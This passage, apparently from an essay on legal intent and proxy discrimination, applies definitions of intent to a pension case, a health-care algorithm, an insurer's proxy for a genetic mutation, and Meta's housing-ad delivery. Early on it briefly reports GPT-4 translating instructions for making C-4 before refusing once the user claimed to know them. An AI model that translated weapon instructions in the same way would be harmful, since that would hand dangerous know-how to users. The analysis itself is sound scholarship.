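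Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a narrower definition that one can test by experiment. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that the outcome would have happened anyway. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money regardless, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn regardless, he would start the fire all the same, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. In the formal version, an agent follows a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and utility measures how well things go for it. The agent intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy for which:

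expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the chosen policy would have left it

People sometimes act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so the definition allows fixing several outcomes together. It requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes the inequality true, which excludes side effects that contribute nothing.

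Often nobody knows an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also test for intent behaviourally, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical attention.

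Another of their trials shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. The test works only if the experimenter changes the outcome and nothing else.

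### Running the test on both cases

Whether the department's surcharge passes depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the alternative is to charge everyone the men's rate. The fund would run short, but if the city guaranteed to cover the shortfall, the lower rate would have served the department's purpose equally well. On this comparison, the department intended only to fund its pensions.

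But it could also have charged everybody the same, somewhat higher rate. If men and women earned the same on average, the rate that raises the same money, as a multiple of the men's old rate, is:

(10,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 1.1484) / 12,000 = 1.025

The surcharge raised no more money than this plan would have. The department defended it as fair to male employees because it spared them a 2.5% increase. If someone had promised to reimburse the men for that increase, the equal rate would have been just as good. On this comparison, the department intended the two sexes to pay different amounts, without any ill will toward women. The definition requires a set of alternatives that the agent could have chosen, and in a lawsuit the two sides would argue about which alternatives to include.

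For the health-care algorithm, we first have to decide who or what the agent is. The finished model is a poor candidate because it would give patients the same scores whatever was guaranteed to happen afterwards. For example, it would give Black patients the same scores even if the hospital had already decided to keep them all out of the program. By this test, the model does not intend to exclude them, but only because it does not intend anything.

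The training procedure does adapt, because it adjusts the model until the error is low. It would arrive at the same model even if Black patients were certain to be excluded from the program, since the program plays no part in calculating the error. Their exclusion is therefore a side effect, though their low scores may not be. Suppose we fix each Black patient's predicted cost at the value the model gave it, then train again. At Hospital A the model stays the same, provided that White patients' visit counts cover the same range, because White patients' costs still come to $1,000 a visit. At Hospital B the model stops using the district, because training can now reduce only White patients' errors, and the best prediction for them is $9,000 in both districts. The low scores for Black patients were therefore a means of reducing the error at Hospital B, but a by-product at Hospital A.

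An expert witness could demonstrate this difference, but "intention" may be too strong a word for it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and that it suits systems better the more they resemble rational agents. Their definition also concerns the outcomes an action is meant to produce, while disparate treatment concerns the facts a decision depends on. A patient's race is not an outcome of her score. To find out whether the score depended on her race, one would have to change her race, or whatever stands in for it, and see whether the score changed. The Court in *Manhart* did much the same when it asked how the department would have treated a man.

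The developers and the hospital are agents in the ordinary sense. They chose to predict spending, presumably because they had the data and wanted to find expensive patients. If so, they would have made the same choice even if Black patients were certain to miss out whatever they chose, so the disparity was a side effect for them too.

### Whether a model can hold an intent

If Xiang and Raji are right that only humans can have intent, then a training procedure's "means" are a figure of speech. Ashton points to animals as evidence that intent does not require a human brain. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and bee colonies send out scouts to compare nest sites before settling on one. These examples make it hard to rule out machine intent in principle. But a cost predictor does nothing like making a tool, so Xiang and Raji seem right about this kind of model.

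That matters less than one might think, since the department lost in *Manhart* simply because its formula used a protected characteristic. *Manhart* leaves open whether the same holds when nobody wrote the characteristic into the formula. Xiang and Raji themselves warn against looking only at the list of inputs. They criticize a 2019 proposal by the US housing department to shield algorithms that use neither protected characteristics nor close proxies, because leaving out such inputs does not rule out a causal connection.

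Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also think that today's AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, but they worry that companies could escape liability that requires intent by replacing people with software. They recommend that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a statute requires a guilty state of mind, they would instead ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care.

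Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law takes people's mental states into account to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats had to show that the defendant had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Otherwise, people unsure which statements are illegal might censor themselves. Software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

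They apply this presumption to defamation and copyright, but it fits discrimination less well. Anyone who knows that Black patients get less care can foresee that a spending forecast will rank them too low, so under the presumption the algorithm would intend the disparity. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would produce a similar disparity, but under *Feeney* he would not intend it even if he foresaw it. Ayres and Balkin want to stop people from reducing their duties by switching to software, but here switching would increase those duties. The liberty argument is also weaker here. The intent requirement leaves employers and governments free to adopt policies that affect groups unevenly, and they still have an interest in that freedom when software carries out the policy.

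Their standard of reasonable care is more promising. A court could ask whether a careful developer would have compared spending with illness for each race before selling the product. Test reports can answer that question because it concerns the developer's conduct, not anyone's state of mind. But the standard amounts to a negligence rule, which disparate treatment law doesn't include, so a legislature would probably have to enact it.

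Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that the main obstacle is opacity. If nobody can tell how a model reaches its outputs, a court can't discover the reasons for them. The outputs also reveal little about the intentions of the people who built the model, since they may not have foreseen what it would do. Bathaee thinks strict liability, which requires no fault, would be a poor solution because people can't take precautions against effects they can't foresee. A rule requiring transparency might shut out small companies and whole classes of models. Bathaee prefers a sliding scale. If a model only assists human decision-makers, the existing tests of intent should mostly still work. If it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it was, what constraints its makers or users placed on it, and how closely they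 monitored it.

Opacity was not the main difficulty in either case. The department's schedule was visible. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity to the target variable by comparing scores with illness, and a court could ask the people who chose that variable why they chose it. Opacity does make it harder to tell Hospital A from Hospital B, although anyone with the training data can learn a good deal by retraining the model under altered conditions. The sliding scale would not help tell them apart, because it measures how careful a company was, and a careless company's model may still not use race.

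### The corporate analogy

A company has no mind of its own either, yet courts regularly find that companies have acted intentionally. Some recent proposals would let courts treat AI systems the same way without making them legal persons. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates an AI system's legal status from the question of who its conduct should be attributed to. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and applies them to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems.

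The usual objection, which Ashton also mentions, is that companies consist of people who have intentions. Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical version of this objection in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has recognized legal persons that are not human, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and, recently, rivers. These have all acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced, whereas an AI agent may act without any such person behind it.

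The objection is strong in discrimination law. In *Staub*, the law could attribute a supervisor's motive to the hospital. If nobody involved in a cost predictor had a motive concerning race, there is nothing to attribute. A court could instead ascribe an intention to the model or its training, but it would need a test for which intentions to ascribe, and the choice of test would decide the case. If the court applied Ashton's broad clause to the training procedure and waived the need for foresight, it would rule against both Hospital A and Hospital B. Under the test from Ward and colleagues, it would rule against only Hospital B. That result fits *Manhart* better, because only Hospital B's model relies on race to predict cost.

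*Manhart* also suggests how a court could avoid ascribing a mind to anything. The court could treat a trained model as a much longer version of the department's contribution schedule and check whether the result changes with the person's race or sex. But the department knew that its schedule charged women more for being women, while an employer that buys a cost predictor with no column for sex may not know that the model infers sex from other data. Title VII may not require the employer to know, since its wording covers an individual who fared worse because of her sex, but *Feeney*'s test does require knowledge.

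## An insurer's model that finds substitutes for a banned characteristic

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. State rules for life insurers vary. The banned information often predicts what an insurer wants to know. For example, people with more than a certain number of repeats in the HTT gene almost always develop Huntington's disease. An insurer that obeys such a law keeps genetic test results out of its data. But Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a model trained on the remaining data will tend to find a substitute. In their main example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group about testing for inherited cancer risk.

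Some invented numbers show what this does to premiums. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 people. A hundred of them carry a mutation and will cost $50,000 each, and the other 900 will cost $1,000 each. The law bars the insurer from using the mutation, so its data has no column for it. There is a column for membership of a patient support group, which has 69 members: 60 carriers and nine other people, perhaps relatives. The model's best predictions are the average costs:

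- members: (60 × $50,000 + 9 × $1,000) / 69 = about $43,600
- non-members: (40 × $50,000 + 891 × $1,000) / 931 = about $3,100

Without the membership column, the model would predict $5,900 for everyone. With it, the average prediction is about $27,400 for carriers and $3,500 for everybody else. That gap is about half what it would be if the insurer used genetic tests. Nine healthy people also pay for a mutation they don't have, while 40 carriers pay very little because they never joined the group.

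Now suppose the insurer could add a column for the mutation. Carriers cost $50,000 and everyone else costs $1,000, whether or not they belong to the group, so membership doesn't help predict cost once carrier status is known.

### Where the predictive power comes from

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms members of a protected class and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. Charging group members more is useful to the insurer only because most of them are carriers. The insurer need not know this. It may never have checked which columns its model relies on, and even if it had, it might not realize why group membership predicts claims.

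The Facebook group in their example worked to make genetic testing more available to African Americans, so Black applicants would also disproportionately face the higher premiums. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless deny that membership is a proxy for race. If the insurer controlled for race, by comparing Black members with Black non-members and White members with White non-members, membership would predict claims as well as before. Prince and Schwarcz assume here that factors such as income and access to healthcare account for any racial gap in life expectancy. They call the harm to Black applicants "fortuitous" and would treat it as ordinary disparate impact.

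By the same test, the district was a proxy for race at Hospital B, the hypothetical hospital where doctors ordered less care for Black patients.

So the definition depends on how the feature, the protected characteristic and the outcome are connected. Prince and Schwarcz describe several possibilities, and Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, draw similar ones as causal graphs, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect:

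- Mutation → membership, and mutation → cost. The mutation makes people ill and also leads them to join the group. No other data would make the mutation irrelevant, so a model that lacks it always gains from a substitute.
- Sex → careful driving → fewer claims, and sex → part-time work. Young women drive more safely than young men on average, but care is difficult to measure. A car insurer's model might use part-time work to infer sex, and sex to infer care. If cars start to record sudden stops, the model can use those instead.
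- Sex → height → performance in a job that suits tall people, and sex → viewing habits. If the data has no column for height, a model may use Netflix viewing habits as a stand-in for sex because sex predicts height. Adding a column for height removes the reason to do so.
- Education → vocabulary, education → qualifications, and education → religion. Suppose that educated people use different words and are less religious. A hiring model that scores vocabulary would then disadvantage religious applicants, but its accuracy would owe nothing to religion. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination.

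Real cases often mix these patterns. Women live longer than men partly because of biology, partly because of habits such as smoking, and perhaps partly because of social roles that nobody can measure well. When a model infers sex from people's names to predict their lifespans, all of these causes make its predictions more accurate.

It can also be hard to tell which pattern applies. American car and home insurers use credit information to set premiums, and critics say it stands in for income or race. Prince and Schwarcz find this plausible in principle, but think much of the evidence suggests that credit information measures how careful people are. The premiums would be the same under either explanation.

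### Proxy capacity and proxy use

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), the computer scientist Michael Tschantz breaks other researchers' definitions of the term into their elements. The two main elements are proxy capacity, or how accurately someone could recover the protected characteristic from a feature, and proxy use, or whether the feature helps determine the model's output.

The support group has a lot of capacity. Guessing that every member carries the mutation and every non-member doesn't would be correct for 951 of the 1,000 people. Without the membership column, the best guess is that nobody carries it, which is correct for 900. To measure use, an investigator can take one applicant, change only her membership, and run the model again. Her predicted cost changes by about $40,500. If the insurer kept the column in its database but removed it from the model, the capacity would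 stay the same and the use would fall to zero.

Both are matters of degree, and capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to the protected characteristic worldwide, closely related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia, and closely related in Atlanta. A vendor that sells its model worldwide but has most of its customers in Atlanta could argue about whether the feature is a proxy.

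A feature can have both capacity and use without being a proxy in any troubling sense. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia ought to rely on it. Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, since the test and the disease are more closely related to each other than either is to race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids this result because it covers a feature only when, in Tschantz's terms, its capacity is the reason the model uses it.

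One way to check for substitution is to train the model twice, with and without the protected characteristic, and compare how much weight it gives to the suspected substitute. In a simple formula for the invented insurer, the weight on membership would be about $40,500 without the mutation column and zero with it. Tschantz points out that the check can fail when the two columns are nearly interchangeable. If every carrier joined the group and nobody else did, a common method called ridge regression would split the weight equally between the two columns, and nobody could tell from the weights alone which was the substitute. The check also requires data on who carries the mutation. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law should allow, and perhaps require, companies to collect such data so that someone can test their models.

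Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, put causes into the definition itself. They distinguish a protected characteristic, such as race, from the proxies for it that an algorithm has access to, such as a name or visual features. A proxy, for them, is a feature that lies downstream of the protected characteristic in a causal graph and that people have decided to label as a proxy. The choice of label is a moral one. As *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains, modelers may accept some of a characteristic's influence on a decision and mark only those features that they think should make no difference. A model then discriminates by proxy if, for some prediction,

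Pr(prediction | do(member)) ≠ Pr(prediction | do(non-member))

The "do" means setting the value, as in an experiment, instead of selecting people who already have it. If someone enrolled all 1,000 people in the support group, the model would predict $43,600 for each of them, although joining a group gives nobody a mutation. If someone removed them all, it would predict $3,100 for each. So the model discriminates by proxy if the modelers have labeled membership a proxy.

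This is broader than changing one input and holding the rest fixed, because setting a feature can change others that depend on it. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's college major but a lot to years of programming experience. Computer science students start programming earlier, so setting everyone's major would change their experience and therefore their scores. Under the causal definition, the model could discriminate by proxy on the basis of major, even though changing only that entry on an application would barely affect the result.

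The causal definition is also too narrow. Suppose a woman joined the support group when her father became ill. His mutation explains both her own mutation and her membership, but hers did not cause her to join. Her membership would therefore not be downstream of her mutation, though it would predict her costs equally well. Tschantz makes a similar objection with the example of an employer that asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts, in order to avoid workers with high health costs. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other.

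### Why removing the characteristic fails

The insurer's data never had a column for the mutation, but the model still used information about it. A regulator that noticed the support group could ban that column too. But suppose 50 carriers and 25 other people have visited a website about the disease. The model would then predict about $33,700 for visitors and $3,600 for everyone else. These predictions are less accurate than those based on membership, but still better for the insurer than predicting $5,900 for everyone.

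Eventually a regulator would run out of obvious columns to ban, but a model can also combine weak ones. Suppose there are three shopping habits, each shared by half the carriers and a tenth of everyone else, and otherwise unrelated to each other. Someone with one particular habit has a 36% chance of being a carrier. For someone with all three, the chance is:

0.1 × 0.5³ / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.1³) = 0.93

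No regulator would think of these habits as genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz argue that banning obvious proxies works fairly well against people, who rarely discover obscure ones by accident, whereas models routinely find them in training. They therefore consider proxy discrimination by software practically inevitable when a banned characteristic predicts the outcome and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. If the characteristic is predictive only because it stands in for something measurable, as sex does for height, adding that measurement to the data can solve the problem.

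*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) formally defines a feature as a proxy if, in some context, knowing it lets you infer the protected characteristic. A feature can therefore be a proxy even if it reveals little by itself. The paper takes examples from a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing money to buy a car. A fictional applicant, Yahya, gets a good credit rating for reasons that include being single and wanting a car. His sex is not among the reasons, but in that dataset only a man could be both single and borrowing for a car.

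Sonna and Grastien also prove that, whenever such a proxy exists, two models can give the same answer for every real applicant even though only one of them changes its answer when the applicant's sex is changed. A company could therefore pass the simple test of changing an applicant's sex by rewriting its formula. Sonna and Grastien's own definition may catch too much, though, since people who borrow for cars could repay more reliably for reasons unrelated to being men.

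A programmer who wants to delete every proxy for race therefore has to decide first what counts as one, which *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls "far from obvious". Deleting all information about a person would remove every proxy. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that a retailer cannot discriminate by proxy against customers whose AI agents shop for them anonymously, although those customers could not prove discrimination either. A life insurer cannot delete everything, because it has to know whom it is insuring.

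### Whether a proxy needs a purpose

In American law, discrimination by proxy used to mean intentional discrimination. The standard example is redlining. After laws in the mid-twentieth century barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods. They claimed to have other reasons, but insurance textbooks of the 1950s told underwriters to find out an applicant's race, and later studies found that redlining did not accurately reflect the areas' risk. Redlining was disparate treatment because the companies chose the neighborhoods for their racial makeup.

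The Supreme Court used the word "proxy" in the same way in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. A company had fired an employee whose pension was about to vest, and he sued for age discrimination. The Court held that years of service are "analytically distinct" from age, though the two are correlated. It added that pension status could be a proxy for age if an employer targeted workers with a particular pension status because it assumed they were older.

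Prince and Schwarcz drop the requirement of purpose. In their account, a proxy is still useful because of its link to the protected group, but the aim can be innocent, such as predicting claims. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) contrasts this account with two others. One is the intentional account, which she finds in *Feeney*. Under it, veteran status would have been a proxy for sex only if Massachusetts had chosen it because it correlates with sex. Hellman points out that machine learning would then involve almost no proxies, since hardly anyone deliberately directs a program to exclude a group.

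The other is historical, and its main defender is the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (Johnson, 2024), she asks what it means for an algorithm with access only to neutral features to make decisions on the basis of a protected one. The subtitle is "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional". The first "intentional" means done on purpose, and the second seems to be the philosophers' term for being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. According to an abstract for one of her talks, published in York University's YFile, she rejects both theories that rely on overly intellectual views of people's intentions and theories that reduce proxy use to mere correlation.

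According to Hellman, Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when past discrimination against a group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. On this view, the feature need not correlate with group membership today. A lender that uses zip codes would be using a proxy if the zip codes single out certain borrowers because of past housing discrimination, whether or not anyone at the bank intended this.

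Hellman tests the accounts on two cases. In one, a lender's algorithm has no information about race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and it turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Under Johnson's account, the zip code is a proxy for race. Hellman thinks it is not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's, because zip codes also reflect income and wealth and would still predict repayment after controlling for race. But this reading requires all of the predictive power to come from the link with race, and Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". If controlling for race reduced the gap in predicted default between two zip codes from ten percentage points to seven, the zip code would arguably be a proxy to the extent of those three points.

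Hellman's other case is the Facebook group. Prince and Schwarcz's definition fits it well, but Johnson's probably does not, since people with a genetic disease would form support groups even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. This is a serious gap in Johnson's definition if the aim is to decide what an insurer may do.

Hellman doubts that such examples can tell us what a proxy is. She thinks that when people feel that membership of the group is a proxy for the mutation, they are really judging that the law should treat a decision based on membership like one based on the mutation. She draws a comparison with voting by proxy. If Sarah appoints Paul to vote for her at a club meeting, he is her proxy because she chose him, however often they agree. What counts as a proxy in voting depends on what voting is for. A theory of proxies in discrimination law likewise depends on what discrimination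 is and why the law protects certain characteristics.

Everyone can accept that the support group predicts cost only through the mutation and that nobody at the insurer wanted to harm carriers, and still disagree about what the ban on genetic information is for. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a law against using a trait that does predict costs exists mainly to prevent certain outcomes, such as people with bad test results being unable to find work. On that view, how the outcome came about is secondary. If the ban were aimed only at hostile or careless insurers, there would be less reason to worry about an unintended proxy.

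### Disparate treatment or disparate impact

Prince and Schwarcz class intentional proxy discrimination as disparate treatment and unintentional proxy discrimination as disparate impact. They assume that software cannot intend anything, but say the discrimination may be intentional if someone at the company knows about it and keeps using the model. *Feeney* makes that doubtful, because it requires purpose and not just knowledge. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, in a 1997 article that Tschantz quotes, thought that someone who uses a proxy without knowing why it works is innocent, but that continuing to use it after learning why is morally almost the same as adopting it for that reason.

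If the insurer's model falls under disparate impact, carriers may have no claim. People can bring disparate impact claims against employers and landlords, but state insurance laws generally don't recognize them. Where a claim is available, the model's accuracy helps the insurer. In the invented example, using membership reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from $14,700 to about $10,500. The insurer could present this as a business necessity, and a less accurate model without the membership column would not serve it equally well. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that current disparate impact law cannot control this kind of discrimination.

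Tschantz describes a proposal by Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann to make the defense harder to establish. An employer would have to show that its model's scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it. A court should assume that the model was just using some factors as stand-ins for race unless the employer showed otherwise. Under the same rule, the insurer would lose if it honestly explained why its model used support group membership, since membership predicts cost only because members tend to carry the mutation.

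The alternative is to treat the insurer's pricing as disparate treatment, as if the model used the mutation directly. *Manhart* offers some support, since accurate predictions did not excuse the pension fund. Charging members of the support group more amounts to charging for the mutation, with membership as an unreliable indicator of who has it. But the fund's schedule explicitly used the protected characteristic and the insurer's model doesn't, so the insurer would cite *Biggins* to argue that membership is analytically distinct from the mutation.

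*Biggins* is weaker support than it looks. Firing someone just before his pension vests saves money whatever his age, so pension status would remain useful to the employer after controlling for age. It was not a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense either, and the Court did not have to decide what happens when a feature is useful only because of the protected characteristic. Still, its description of a proxy involves an employer that supposes a correlation and acts on it. An American court that followed this language would probably not find disparate treatment unless someone at the insurer knew what membership stood for. (European law can reach a feature that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic without asking about intent.)

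The purpose requirement can also count against people who want to help a disadvantaged group. Hellman quotes a July 2025 Justice Department memorandum warning recipients of federal funds, including universities, that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" are unlawful if they function as proxies and the institution intends to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristic. A university that prefers first-generation students to admit more Black students could violate this standard, while a lender whose model happened to exclude Black borrowers through their zip codes would not. *Feeney* makes purpose necessary, but according to Hellman, whether purpose is enough is still disputed when the aim is greater diversity.

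Prince and Schwarcz suggest that, for some decisions, the law could avoid the question by listing the characteristics companies may use instead of the ones they may not. The Affordable Care Act already does this for health insurance sold to individuals and small employers. Those premiums can vary only with age, smoking, location, and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Membership of a support group isn't on the list, so nobody has to decide whether it is a proxy. Such a list would be much harder to write for hiring, where the relevant facts differ from job to job.

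## Meta's advertising system: who intended the skewed audience?

On Facebook, two companies decide who sees a job ad. In the first stage, called targeting, the advertiser writes the ad, picks an image, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults within 30 miles of a warehouse. That audience is usually larger than the budget can reach, so in the second stage, called delivery, Facebook's owner, Meta, uses a model to choose which of those people see the ad. An advertiser that targets only men leaves evidence of its purpose in its account settings. If it targets everybody and the ad still reaches mostly men, the skew arose in delivery.

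Delivery works by auction. Whenever a user's screen has space for an ad, the platform compares the ads whose audiences include her and shows the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. The platform usually sets the bid as well, because most advertisers specify only a budget.

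Suppose the warehouse's ad for a supervisor has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05. The model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click on it. A rival ad for running shoes has a total value of 0.20 for everyone.

- for a man: 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so he sees the job ad
- for a woman: 10 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15, so she sees the shoes

The model predicts half as many clicks from women as from men, but the audience is entirely male. Real auctions produce less extreme results because the rival ads vary. They can still turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an ad.

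### Experiments with identical targeting

The study of Google's job ads by Datta and colleagues left open whether an advertiser had targeted men. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) avoided that uncertainty by buying hundreds of Facebook ads themselves, for over $8,500. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, and one about cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female, although both had the same budget and neither targeted either sex.

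The image affected the audience most. When the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked. In another trial, they made the images almost transparent, so that users saw a white square. Among all US users, the audience for the invisible "masculine" images was still about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "feminine" ones. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so software must have classified them and predicted whom they would interest.

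Ali and colleagues then ran ads for eleven kinds of job, with five images for each, targeting the same audience at the same time. The lumber job ads reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Black users made up over 72% of the audience for some housing ads and about 51% for others.

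Competition from other advertisers can also skew an audience. In a separate test, the same ad's audience was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, apparently because women cost more to reach. But the job ads all faced the same competition, so competition can't explain the differences between them. The study covers only the researchers' own ads, which they had told Facebook to optimize for clicks, and doesn't measure how skewed job ads are in general.

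These results rule out the advertiser as the source of the skew, but they can't show what information about each user the model used. A woman may not have been shown the lumber ad because her profile listed her as female, or because she had never clicked on anything similar. An outside observer can't tell these two causes apart, though the law may treat them differently.

### The government's case

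In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing ads by race, sex and several other characteristics. The charge partly concerned targeting tools, such as an option to show ads only to men. But HUD also alleged that Facebook itself used protected characteristics to decide who saw an ad, even when the advertiser wanted a broad audience. *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (Axios, 2019) reported HUD's allegation that Facebook used machine learning to group similar users and presumed that they shared an interest, or a lack of interest, in housing ads.

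Facebook replied that it was eager to find a solution but that HUD had insisted on access to user data without adequate safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019). Facebook also said HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their experiments the following month. Facebook had just settled with civil rights groups, agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, but the settlement did not require any change to delivery.

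The case then passed to the Justice Department, which sued in June 2022. Its *Complaint* (2022) contains an unusually full theory of how a company can discriminate intentionally through a learned model. The department alleged that Facebook had acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were among the variables in its delivery algorithms, and that by supplying them Facebook had "intentionally designed" a process that could use protected characteristics to predict who would click. It also alleged that Facebook had recognized that same year that its use of the algorithms involved disparate treatment.

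The complaint also alleges that Facebook did not install technical safeguards or correct skewed results, and that it trained its models on data from the years when advertisers could exclude people by protected characteristics. Someone who never saw a housing ad could not click on one, so a model trained on her record would underestimate her interest.

These allegations support different kinds of claims. Giving a model each user's sex is a choice to let the decision depend on sex. Failing to correct the model's results looks more like carelessness, or like going ahead "in spite of" a disparity, which falls short of intent under *Feeney*.

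The department had also run its own tests. It placed more than 150 ads for randomly chosen houses in two adjacent New York towns, one over 60% Black and the other over 90% white. The audience lived nearby and contained equal numbers of Black and white users with similar incomes, ages and sexes. Facebook showed the ads more than 80,000 times, steering ads for homes in the mostly white town toward white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town toward Black users. According to the department, further tests showed that users' specific, expressed interest in living in either town did not drive the disparities.

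Deleting variables had not worked either. Facebook offered a "lookalike" tool, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Given a list of only men, the original tool delivered an ad to an audience that was 99% male. After Facebook removed sex and other characteristics from the inputs for housing, job and credit ads, the figure was still over 95%. The remaining data can reveal sex. For example, *Algorithmic Advertising Discrimination* (Blass, 2019) notes that someone aged 18 to 22 who lives near Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts, is probably a woman. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing the inputs would not be enough.

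No court ruled on these claims. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied all wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed but only about a millionth of Meta's advertising revenue for 2021. The more important term required Meta to change how it delivered housing ads.

### How well the settlement worked

Meta built what it calls the variance reduction system. For each housing ad, the system compares the groups' shares of the ad's impressions, meaning the times it appears on a screen, with their shares of all the impressions that the eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible impressions but the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, then:

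variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the bids. In the warehouse example, raising the bid for women from 10 to 16 would lift the ad's total value to 0.21, enough to beat the running shoe ad.

The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, but no individual's sex or race. It has learned which adjustments tend to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this succeeds, the effect is the same as using the demographic variables directly.

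The Justice Department's announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, gave targets for the end of 2023. Variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair. The ads were for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and financial products, and the researchers switched the system on by labeling an ad as housing. Without the system, all 18 pairs that measured race had a variance above 10%, so the kind of skew Ali and colleagues found still occurred. With the system, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without the system. The researchers had to estimate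 Meta's baseline by averaging the results of the corrected ads, which makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is.

With the correction, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six pairs of the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, including the group that the system was supposed to help. The settlement also measures variance in impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance.

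Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to do much less. The researchers ran the hair-product ad, which tends to reach Black users, under each label:

| Label on the ad | Share of audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

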